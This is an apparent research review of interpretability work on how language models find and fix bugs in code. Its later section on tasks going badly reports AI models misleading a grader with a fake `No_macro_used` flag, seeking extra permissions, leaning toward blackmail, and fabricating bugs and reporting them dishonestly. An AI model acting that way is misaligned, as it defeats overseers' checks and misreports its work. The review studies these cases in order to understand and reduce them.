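The program with the missing colon counts as a mismatch because it doesn't run. For the second-smallest task, the researcher would have to give the function a neutral name, or the name alone would contradict the task. The researcher should also check how much probability the model assigns to each program, because code that doesn't fit its task may also be improbable text.

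The model can't attend to later tokens, so at the `0` in the second line it hasn't yet processed the loop. A signal at that point could come from recognising a familiar pattern or guessing what follows, but not from simulating the program.

### Counting parentheses

Syntax is the easiest of the four to study, because a model can get it right without working out what the program does. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) tested CodeLlama-7b, a 32-layer model trained on code, on 168 unfinished lines of Python such as `print(str(1`. CodeLlama treats the missing `))` as a single token, so it has to predict the right number of parentheses in one step. It did so 88% of the time. All its mistakes were on lines that needed three closing parentheses and contained nine to eleven opening ones.

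Miller and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the right token typically ranked first from around layer 25 when the line needed two parentheses, but only in the final layers when it needed three or four. They also compared each component's effect on the right token with its effect on a token that had one parenthesis too few. The two attention heads that stood out both attended mainly to the innermost open call. A head in layer 30 consistently favoured the right number. A head in layer 27 always favoured two, which helped on lines that needed two and hurt on the others.

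This mechanism is much simpler than any that could find the bug in the second-largest function, where all the parentheses match. It is also used to complete code, and a model might check finished code differently. The evidence that these heads matter comes from their direct contributions to the output scores, which doesn't establish what would happen without them, since other heads might compensate. The pattern was similar for lines using `str`, `list` or `set`, but the study covers only one model and one language.

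### Forecasting failure before writing any code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features that predict whether a model's code will work. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, problems from MBPP, a collection of about 1,000 short Python exercises. A solution counted as correct if it passed all three tests for its problem. They then searched all 26 layers for the features whose activation differed most between problems the model solved and those it failed.

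They recorded these activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the features can only predict failure. None of the four meanings applies, because there is no code yet to be unusual, invalid or wrong.

The best feature for predicting errors had an F1 score of 0.821, and the best one for predicting correct code had a score of 0.504. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged solutions that really are wrong, with recall *R*, the share of wrong solutions that get flagged:

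$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but have no corresponding representation of correct code. But most of the difference between the two cases comes from how often Gemma fails. It solved only 29.9% of the problems, so labelling every solution incorrect would be right about 70% of the time.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
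|---|---|---|---|
| Error feature | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Call every solution wrong | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
| Correctness feature | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Call every solution correct | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |

If the test problems had about the average pass rate, the error feature does no better than the rule that ignores the model, while the correctness feature does slightly better than its equivalent rule. On a measure that doesn't depend on the failure rate, both features scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, so each contains a weak signal. The error feature's F1 rose to 0.986 when the researchers made the model's sampling more random. They interpret this as robustness, but the score would also rise if more random sampling produced more wrong programs.

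Di Cicco (2026) reports a stronger forecast in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. A linear probe on Qwen3-4B's activations at the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first attempt would succeed on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It scored 0.881 on the same scale. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, perhaps because longer prompts describe harder problems. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still scored 0.842. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about the model's chances, but a model could register that a task is hard without recognising a mistake in any code.

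### Steering towards correct code

Tahimic and Cheng also tested whether they could improve the model's code by changing its activations. They used different features for this test, chosen because they were active much more often on one kind of problem than on the other. The best "correct" feature was in layer 16. While the model wrote its solution, they multiplied this feature's direction by 29 and added it to the residual stream.

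Adding the feature for correct code fixed 4.04% of the solutions that had been wrong and broke 14.66% of those that had been right. At Gemma's normal pass rate, that means about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 problems. Some of the repairs were substantial. In one, the model had written a function that gave every character in a string a count of zero, and after steering it wrote a loop that counted them properly. Adding the feature for incorrect code mostly made the model repeat the digit 8.

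The researchers then altered the model so that no layer could write the "correct" direction into the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the solutions that had been right, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature. The direction clearly affects the model's output, but the altered model often produced only comments or nothing at all. This suggests that the model needs the direction to write code at all, which is different from using it to distinguish right code from wrong.

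Steering towards correct code also increased attention to the test cases in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, and steering the other way reduced it by 12.7. Tahimic and Cheng infer that success depends on attending to the tests rather than to the problem description. The experiment doesn't establish that the extra attention caused the repairs, since the same steering broke more programs than it fixed.

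None of these tests involved the error-predicting feature, so it is unknown whether the model uses it. Tahimic and Cheng suggest using the feature as an alarm, so that developers steer the model only when it seems about to fail. But the feature's precision and recall imply that it flags about 98% of all solutions, so developers would still steer the model on nearly all the correct ones.

### Comparing finished programs

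The four meanings do apply when the model processes a finished program. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, paired a correct and an incorrect program for each of many tasks, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. They then looked for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest such direction is the difference between the group averages, and a new program's score is how far its activation *h* extends along it:

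$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{h}_{\text{incorrect}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used a related method, which finds the axis along which the pairs vary most. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval and BigCodeBench. At picking the correct program out of four, the best accuracy for each model and benchmark ranged from 41% to 63%, compared with 25% for guessing. The method was more accurate than choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability, or the one in which it expressed the most confidence.

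One of their examples suggests that the direction doesn't only reflect how unusual the text is. The task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and the faulty program stepped through the odd positions instead. CodeLlama gave this program a higher probability than the correct one, yet the direction ranked the correct one higher.

But the two programs also differ in style, since the correct one is a single line built around `sum` and the faulty one is a loop. In all the data used to find the direction, the correct program was the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one came from a model, so the direction might partly reflect who wrote the code. It must reflect more than authorship, though, because it also helped to choose among several attempts by the same model. On HumanEval, this improved on the model's direct answer by an average of 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for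 the best existing ranking method. On BigCodeBench the improvement was 51.1%, though choosing an attempt at random gave 32.5%.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, removed the differences in style by taking correct programs and introducing one small fault into each. They used 20 kinds of edit, such as changing `==` to `!=`, `and` to `or`, or a 5 to a 6. In this research, these pairs come closest to the control programs in the table above.

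Cleaner pairs did not produce a better direction, which suggests that irrelevant differences in style were not the original direction's only problem. On BigCodeBench, the new direction separated the edited programs from the originals with high accuracy, but this accuracy did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's candidate solutions. A model's own mistakes tend to look natural, whereas edits made by a fixed rule may be unusual compared with the working code the model has processed. If so, the new direction would mainly detect unusual text. Ribeiro and colleagues could test this by keeping only the edited programs that are at least as probable as the originals under the model.

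Both studies use the directions only to score programs, so they do not show whether the model relies on these directions when it judges or repairs code.

### Judging one line at a time

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to judge whether individual lines of code were correct from the structure of the model's computation. They had the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b solve MBPP problems in Python and translated versions of the problems in Java and C++. For each line, they built an attribution graph and summarised it with numbers such as how many features were active, how much influence passed through error nodes, and how densely the nodes were connected. They then trained a classifier based on decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the line was wrong.

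CodeCircuit scored 79.9 for Python, 68.1 for Java and 72.2 for C++, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best alternative scored 51.4, 57.5 and 59.1. Most of the alternatives are simple measures of the model's certainty, whereas CodeCircuit learned from labelled examples, so its training may explain part of the advantage. Even in Python, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong lines would also flag 78% of the correct ones.

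The labels are a bigger problem. GPT-4o judged each line and was told that once a line violated the task, every later line counted as wrong too. In the second-largest function, this rule would mark the whole loop as wrong because of the line above it. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong. They also have more text before them, which could affect the size and shape of their graphs, so a classifier could do fairly well by estimating how far into the program a line is. He and colleagues don't report how well the line number alone would do. Their method's score rose from about 80 to almost 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. They attribute this to richer activations in longer programs, but the labelling rule might produce the same trend.

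The researchers' causal evidence is a single example. While writing a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, the model wrote `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, a mistake that can make the loop run forever. The researchers traced the mistake to one feature, which they interpret as a "greedy matching" habit. When they set that feature to zero and ran the model again, it wrote the correct line.

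This suggests that the feature helped to cause the mistake, but not that the model recognised it, since an activation that produces a bug could be quite different from one that registers it. Strengthening other features also fixed some errors, according to He and colleagues, but they give no success rate or comparison with random features. Their results don't clearly support any one of the four meanings.

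### Looking for signs of safety

A model might also recognise faulty code by failing to find something it expects. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) had Gemma-2-2b classify 472 C and C++ functions, half of which had security weaknesses. The attention heads that differed most between the two groups focused more sharply when the code was safe. The researchers infer that the model mainly looks for familiar signs of safety, such as a check that an index is within bounds, and calls code vulnerable when it doesn't find them.

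This is close to recognising a familiar bug, except that the familiar pattern comes from good code. Such a method would flag the second-largest function if the model predicted minus infinity, and would wrongly flag it even when the function is used only on people's heights.

The results of the study's causal tests do not fit its conclusion well. If the model calls code vulnerable because signs of safety are missing, disabling the parts that detect those signs should make it call more code vulnerable. In the experiments, disabling parts of the model mostly made it call vulnerable code safe, which suggests that the model also needs positive evidence of a weakness.

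### "ERROR" in Claude's activations

The J-lens result mentioned earlier comes from a much more capable model. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed code containing a bug, the lens returned the word "ERROR", although, according to Anthropic, nobody had pointed out the bug. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this prompt and five others, including a face drawn in text characters and a raw protein sequence, to illustrate what the lens can find.

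A single prompt can't show how often "ERROR" appears on faulty code, whether it also appears on correct code, or whether Claude uses it. The word is compatible with all four meanings. A fifth possibility is that Claude was anticipating the program's output rather than judging the code. The lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, and many programs print "error" when they crash.

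Another test in the experiment with Spanish passages suggests that a model can detect that something is out of place without using its J-space. The researchers inserted a French sentence and asked Claude whether the language changed partway through. Claude answered "yes", and it still did so after the swap of "Spanish" for "French". Results were similar across eight passages. If Claude detects bugs the same way, "ERROR" might be a label for a conclusion it reached outside the J-space, and deleting the word might not stop Claude from finding the bug.

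A good next step would be to test the control programs by showing Claude the original second-largest function, once with a task that allows any numbers and once with a task about heights. If "ERROR" appeared only for the first task, a reaction to the code alone could not explain it. The researcher could then transfer the representation of the task from one prompt to the other and check whether "ERROR" and Claude's verdict changed to match.

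### Other languages, other bugs, larger models

A general signal of faulty code should work across programming languages, because the same mistake can occur in any of them. He et al. tested this by training their classifier on one language and applying it to another.

| Trained on | Score on Python | Score on Java | Score on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| Java | 55.4 | 68.1 | 59.3 |
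| C++ | 53.2 | 58.7 | 72.2 |
| Best alternative method | 51.4 | 57.5 | 59.1 |

Most of what the classifier learned seems to be specific to one language or dataset. Its score drops sharply in every transfer test. On C++, the classifier trained on Java barely beats the best alternative, and the one trained on Python falls below it. The paper nevertheless describes the transfer as robust, because every score beats a simple measure of the model's confidence.

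Transfer between kinds of bug also looks poor. The direction that Ribeiro and colleagues built from small edits did not help with models' own mistakes. They also compared 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, data and model, and found that the best prompt, position and model differed between the two benchmarks.

Tahimic and Cheng report that their error feature still works after Google trained Gemma to follow instructions, with an F1 score of 0.772. But this version of Gemma solves 38.4% of the problems, so labelling every solution wrong would give an F1 score of 0.762. Their steering also still worked in this version, though it fixed only 2.93% of the wrong solutions.

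Apart from the Claude example, all these studies used models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Gemma-2-2b fails most of the short exercises in MBPP. Di Cicco also wanted to test whether successful self-repair leaves a trace in Qwen3-4B's activations, but the model repaired its own code too rarely to tell. Models this weak may seldom compute a mismatch between code and task, so researchers would be more likely to find one in a model that regularly finds bugs.

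## How a model locates and repairs a fault

After a model detects that a program is wrong, it must work out what the program does, find the faulty line, choose a change, and revise that change if a test fails. Researchers have learned the most about the first of these steps, simulating the program, and the least about how a model chooses a change.

| Operation | Variable level | Algorithm level |
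|---|---|---|
| Simulate the run | Interventions show that models use some intermediate results in short programs | Accounts exist for small models trained on a single task |
| Locate the cause | Probes find the faulty line more often than chance, but may not read what the model uses | No known account |
| Choose a repair | One intervention, on a model writing new code | No known account |
| Revise after a failed test | Probes can partly tell whether the code passes its tests | No known account |

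### Simulating the run

The simplest form of simulating a program is looking up a variable. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to do this. It was trained on 17-line programs in which every line except the last sets a variable to a number or to another variable. Given `a = 4`, `b = a` and `c = b`, for example, the model has to trace `c` back to 4. At first it guessed, then it favoured assignments near the top of the program, and later it learned a method that works in general. Interventions showed that it uses the residual stream as a memory for looking up variables, and that certain attention heads carry the assignments between positions. This account describes the model's algorithm, but only for programs without loops.

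A loop also has to update its variables. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined updates with a rearrangement task like the one described earlier. The models learned one of two algorithms. One resembles an associative scan, which combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. The other first works out whether the overall rearrangement takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps, then does the scan. The first step is easy to compute and rules out half of the possible results.

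A model could handle the second-largest function in a similar way. For [7, 3, 2, 5], it could find the two largest numbers in each half, (7, 3) and (5, 2), and merge them into (7, 5). The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, so 128 numbers need only seven. But the pair (5, 2) never occurs when the loop runs, so a researcher who looked only for the loop's values of `first` and `second` could miss part of the computation.

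Ordinary language models may not track values as they change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on the contents of boxes after a series of changes. The models tended to gather the relevant information when they needed it, instead of updating every box after each change. Similarly, a model might hold no value for `second` until it has to say what the function returns.

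### From decodable to usable

An answer can also be present in a model's activations before the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave 16 models short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and tested it in two ways. A linear probe tried to read the answer from it. They also copied the activation into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers finish. If those layers produce the right digit, the activation holds the answer in a form that the model itself can use. The shortened prompt may favour some digits anyway, so the researchers subtracted the scores it gives without a transplant:

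$$\text{prediction} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{unpatched}}\big)$$

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first gave the correct answer an average of 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth, before both tests succeeded together. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. The measure makes some gap likely, because the later point also requires the probe to be correct, and a probe that chooses among ten digits will sometimes be correct early by luck. However, the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row.

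The two tests also distinguish two ways of failing, which become more common in different kinds of program:

| Change in the program | Programs solved | Failure that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls nested three deep instead of one | 61.1% to 2.5% | The answer is decodable but never becomes usable |
| Four arithmetic steps instead of two | 42.6% to 12.6% | The answer becomes usable, then later layers lose it |

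When later layers had lost the answer, putting the earlier activation back into a later layer corrected 47.8% of the mistakes. When the answer had never become usable, the researchers took the activation in which the probe first found the answer and put it into the last few layers, which corrected 22% to 38%.

Chen and colleagues also compared loops with "unrolled" versions of the same programs, which write out every repetition as separate lines. The probe found the answer at similar depths in both, but the answer became usable more often in the loops. Chen and colleagues traced much of this advantage to late MLPs in programs that update two linked variables. On 69 pairs of programs, copying the outputs of two such MLPs from the loop run into the unrolled run closed 82.6% of the gap in the right answer's score, while copying outputs from a random program closed 29.5%. Both versions of a program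 have the same answer, however, so the copied outputs may just carry that answer. The copying corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers, and it doesn't explain what the MLPs compute.

### Simulating in writing

Some models write down the values of variables as they simulate a program. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model learned from records of running Python programs, including more than 120 million functions. It writes each line the program would execute, followed by the variables' values. For the second-largest function, it would record `first` and `second` as 0, then go through the loop one line at a time.

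Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, looked for where this breaks down. The model predicted the right output for 85.0% of the short programs in a benchmark called CruxEval-O. It was weakest on strings of text, solving only 25% of the problems with five nested string operations but all 70 of those with five nested operations on other kinds of data. Rahmani attributes this to how software splits text into tokens. For instance, the separator `-.` is a single token by itself, but that token doesn't appear when the model processes `a-.-.b`, so the model may fail to find the separator.

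On a rearrangement task written as Python code, accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. The model had usually written the wrong next line of the program, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model still had the right values after 128 steps in 90% of runs. Under Adnan and Kuhn's simple model of accumulating errors, that is about 99.9% accuracy per step. The model was therefore much better at updating variables than at reproducing the program's lines in order. These behavioural tests do not show how the network computes an update, but they make the problem smaller, since an explanation of this model's simulation could deal with one update at a time.

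### Locating the cause

Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the Bug?*, tested whether a model's activations contain the location of a fault. Their Bug Attention Probe is a trainable attention layer that reads the activations of an unchanged language model. It learns from programs labelled only as faulty or not faulty. Researchers call this weak supervision, because nobody tells the probe which line is wrong. To make its judgement, the probe gives each token *t* a weight *α*<sub>t</sub> and combines the activations accordingly. After training, the researchers add up the weights in each line and select the line with the highest total:

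$$\text{score}(\text{line } i) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{line } i} \alpha_t$$

With activations from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the selected line was faulty 35% of the time on average across eight sets of programs. The results depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Random line | Asking GPT-4o | Bug Attention Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax errors (three sets) | 9% | 28% | 54% |
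| Bugs from real Java projects (one set) | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| Small mistakes in a single statement (two sets) | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Security weaknesses (two sets) | 4% | 2% | 16% |

The probe did best on syntax errors. Other methods beat it on three of the eight datasets. On newer bugs from the Java collection, it was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for choosing a line at random. On code of 60 lines or more, it did little better than chance.

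Even a perfect score would not show that the model locates faults in this way, because the weights belong to the probe and not to any of the model's own attention heads. The probe consistently beat the underlying model's answers about where the bug was. Either the model's activations contain information that its answers don't use, or the probe, which is much more flexible than a linear one, computed the location itself. To decide between these explanations, a researcher could remove only the part of the activations that the probe relies on. If the model then named a different line, and removing a random part of the same size had no such effect, the model would probably be using that information.

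*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues produced false bug reports in selected examples by fixing the values of certain features. This is causal evidence that those features affect whether a model reports a bug, but it doesn't explain how the model identifies which line is faulty.

### Losing a fault after a harmless change

If a model locates a fault by working out what the code does, it should still find the fault after changes that don't affect the program's behaviour. Haroon, Khan and colleagues tested this in *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* (2025), using 637 Python and 670 Java programs averaging about 250 lines. They inserted simple faults and asked nine models to name the faulty line. Whenever a model succeeded, they made changes of this kind to the program and asked again. Across all 600,010 tasks, the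 models failed to find 78% of the faults they had previously located. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and QwQ 32B.

| Change | Faults that models still located |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 28.7% |
| Misleading comments | 24.6% |
| Code that never runs | 18.5% |
| Functions in a different order (Java only) | about 17% |
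| Misleading names and comments, plus code that never runs | 15.8% |

A fault's position in the program also mattered. Half of the faults that models located were in the first quarter, and only 18% were in the last.

The 78% probably overstates the effect of the changes. The second round included only programs on which a model had already succeeded, and some of those successes must have been lucky. In Python, for example, the models located only 8% to 17% of the loops that ran one step too few or too many. Asking again about the unchanged programs would show how often a model misses, by chance, a fault it found the first time. Misleading comments are also not entirely harmless, because they give false information about what the programmer intended.

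All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so we can't assume the figure applies to current ones. The larger commercial models also handled the changes better than the small open ones. But the type of weakness is plausible, and it resembles the difference Chen and colleagues found between loops and unrolled loops. Haroon and colleagues recorded only the models' answers, so they can't tell whether a model fails to detect the fault in the changed program or detects it and then names another line. Tests like those of Chen and colleagues could distinguish the two.

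### Choosing a repair

Published experiments on how a model chooses between possible repairs are hard to find. In a study by He and colleagues, switching off one feature led a model to write a binary search correctly, but the model did not repair anything itself. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) sets out a plan to trace faults in generated code to components inside a model and then intervene on those components. It has not yet reached the repair stage, and its patching results so far only concern how context affects the name a model uses for a software library.

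The second-largest function needs minus infinity as its starting value. A function that looks for the second-smallest number has `<` in place of `>` and needs plus infinity, so the two repairs differ by a minus sign. While the model writes its repair, a researcher could transplant the representation of the comparison from one function into the other. If the minus sign appears or disappears as a result, the model uses the direction of the comparison to choose the repair. That would still be only a variable-level result, because a model could have memorised which starting value goes with which comparison.

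### Revising after a failed test

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. After a failed test, it has to decide what to change next. For *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the activations of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, during 22,714 attempts at 1,231 real programming tasks. The median attempt took 52 steps and included two edits. Linear probes trained on these activations predicted, with partial success, whether the current code would pass its tests. They scored up to 0.83 (chance is 0.5) on tasks held out of training. The signal was strongest in the middle layers.

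Silva and colleagues tested whether other probes could predict if the code would pass at a later step. For Laguna, predictions 25 steps ahead scored about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. The researchers conclude that agents represent properties of code they have not yet written.

Both results have simpler possible explanations. Before the first edit the original bug is still there, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting whether the agent has changed anything yet. Because agents rarely edit, the code will often be unchanged 25 steps later. The researchers checked their probes against shuffled labels, but this rules out neither explanation. Shuffling labels only among activations from the same stage of a session would be a stricter control.

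Silva and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the agents use this information. To revise a repair, the model also has to register that a test has failed and give up a diagnosis it had accepted. Probes for passing and failing code don't show how it gives up the diagnosis.

### Describing activations in sentences

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a new method that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

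A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, *h*, and writes a description of it, *z*. The reconstructor, *R*, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error of this round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(z) \big\rVert^2$$

Leaving something important out of a description makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbaliser learns to include it. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Unlike the J-lens, they can describe relationships and name things whose names take several tokens.

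The verbaliser's descriptions can also include invented details, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this varied a lot between texts.

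These checks cover claims about the text, which researchers can verify, and may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning. Code adds another difficulty because the verbaliser is a capable language model. If it wrote "the starting value is wrong", it might have worked that out by itself. The researchers speculate that this is less likely than it sounds, because the verbaliser receives only a single activation, not the whole program.

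For the arithmetic problem, the descriptions suggested that Claude had computed 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this: features for "ends in 91" came from the original problem, features for "ends in 92" came from the tool's result, and the first group had more influence on the answer. Claude answered correctly but should have mentioned the conflict. An agent that likewise favored its earlier conclusion over a failed test would keep a wrong diagnosis. The graph shows the competing signals, but not what would give the external result more influence.

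The method takes a lot of computation for long sessions. A description can run to nearly 500 tokens, and the median session in Silva and colleagues' study had about 36,000 tokens, so describing every one could take up to 18 million tokens. Researchers can describe a sample instead, but it may miss the important moment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each of a set of transcripts to find out whether Claude had registered that it was being tested. In the blackmail scenario, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but this suspicion did not appear even in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

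### When the task goes badly

Researchers have so far learned more about cheating than about debugging from reading a model's internal activations on tasks where the model ran into trouble. One example is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on tests of the model before its release. The instructions for a programming task ruled out macros, but the model used one and added a variable called `No_macro_used`, set to true. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model had written nothing of the kind.

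The system card also describes cases in which Mythos tried to give itself extra permissions after it had failed to complete a task by legitimate means. Features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active. Suppressing the features for risk and unsafe code made the model's behaviour more aggressive, so they had apparently been restraining it. A researcher who relied on their labels alone could easily have concluded that they encouraged the behaviour.

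Anthropic's 2026 paper *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* looked for directions in Claude's activations that correspond to emotions. In the blackmail scenario, activity along a direction for desperation rose as the threat to the model came closer. Strengthening this direction made blackmail more likely, while strengthening a direction for calm made it less likely. Macar and colleagues had found that written sentences about survival hardly affected the outcome in this scenario. Although they tested other models, the contrast suggests that a state can strongly affect behaviour without appearing as a reason in the text. Such a state could affect whether an agent keeps looking for a bug or starts to cheat, but it would not explain how the agent finds the bug.

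A more direct test is to check what a model reports after it fails to find a bug. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses 27 long transcripts in which an agent hunts for bugs, finds none, and fabricates one by editing the source code. The researchers put Claude Haiku 4.5 in the agent's position and asked it for a short progress report. A language model scored each report for dishonesty, from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for explicitly presenting the bug as real. Haiku's average score was 0.25.

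The researchers then cut off other transcripts at random points, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Haiku only on a reply based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The test includes no such question, but the dishonesty score still fell to 0.07. After training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared more strongly in the J-space before Haiku began its report. Deleting the J-lens vectors for 176 related words brought the score back up to 0.22. The same deletion left the original model's score at 0.25, so it does not make models less honest in general.

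The training therefore seems to have worked largely by adding these concepts to the J-space, which helps explain why Haiku became more likely to admit that the bug was fake. Haiku took the agent's place after the search was over, so the experiment doesn't show how a model looks for a bug or why it fails to find one.

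## Why some call this a major unknown, and who disagrees

No published account explains how a language model finds the fault in an unfamiliar program and decides what to change. Plenty of useful technology has unexplained parts, so it takes an argument to show that this one deserves special attention. Several researchers have supplied pieces of such an argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Models now solve problems that no person had solved.
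2. Mechanistic accounts cover short tasks, which researchers mostly picked themselves.
3. Joining those accounts together does not explain the long tasks.
4. Without the missing part, people can't reliably predict what a model will do or know when to trust it.

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

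### Fundamental and neglected, but not ranked

Strong statements about how little anyone understands language models are easy to find. Quanta Magazine wrote in 2025 of the researchers who build them that understanding is "about the one thing they haven't achieved". In the same year, Lindsey and colleagues wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the mechanisms behind models' capabilities are mostly unknown. The Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, looks to mathematics for a rigorous theory. All three statements are about models in general.

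Two other statements relate more closely to reasoning. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) call it "a fundamental question" which algorithms language models use to solve problems, and describe the findings so far as largely fragmented. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind calls research on the inner workings of reasoning models "extremely neglected" and thinks "the field is dropping the ball here". But the team is complaining about how few people work on the problem, which it considers highly tractable. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting a model's behaviour in new situations as one of many open problems.

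Several researchers treat the question as a major unknown, but in these statements none of them ranks it against other unknowns or singles out debugging.

### Proofs that no one had written

The claim that models solve new problems is easy to defend in late 2026. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released a proof in September that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. They also report that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers, on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

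People contributed to both the Navier–Stokes proof and the Riemann hypothesis proof. The first started a dispute over how much credit the human mathematicians deserve. For the second, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end. Even so, no earlier proof existed for Claude to copy.

De Toffoli and Duede call the result empty because they think a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs don't. The interpretability gap is a separate problem, because it concerns how the model found the proof. Somebody who understood all 17 million lines would know why the hypothesis is true but not how Claude found the argument. Human mathematicians also publish proofs without explaining what their neurons were doing. New results therefore show that there is something to explain, but they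 don't show that anyone needs the explanation.

### One token against a whole session

Lindsey and colleagues' account of 36 + 59 covers a single forward pass. Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform about 100 steps in sequence during one pass, and about 100,000 while it writes a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. The same arithmetic gives a rough scale for other tasks:

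| Task | Tokens | Most steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 36 and 59 | 1 | 100 |
| Average attempt at a hard mathematics problem in *Thought Anchors* | 4,200 | 420,000 |
| Median coding session recorded by Silva and colleagues | 36,000 | 3.6 million |

The last figure is too high, because some of a session's tokens are probably tool output, which the model can process in parallel. The comparison also exaggerates the gap because a long task may repeat a short one many times, as when Rahmani's code world model updates variables line by line. But even if the gap were a hundred times smaller, the coding session would still take hundreds of times as many steps as the sum.

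Researchers also mostly explain examples they picked themselves, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Jia and Mu describe circuit tracing as "labor-intensive and limited to individual examples". Nguyen and colleagues partly avoided this in their deduction experiments by examining the same three choices across many problems, but those problems had at most 18 facts and rules.

### Which forward pass to explain

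Researchers might still be able to explain a long task by explaining its important moments. Google DeepMind gives an example of why this is hard. A model writes 50 sentences of a wrong approach to a mathematics problem. Then it writes "Wait", spends five sentences checking, proposes another approach, and follows it for 40 sentences to the correct answer. It checks for 15 more sentences and repeats the answer.

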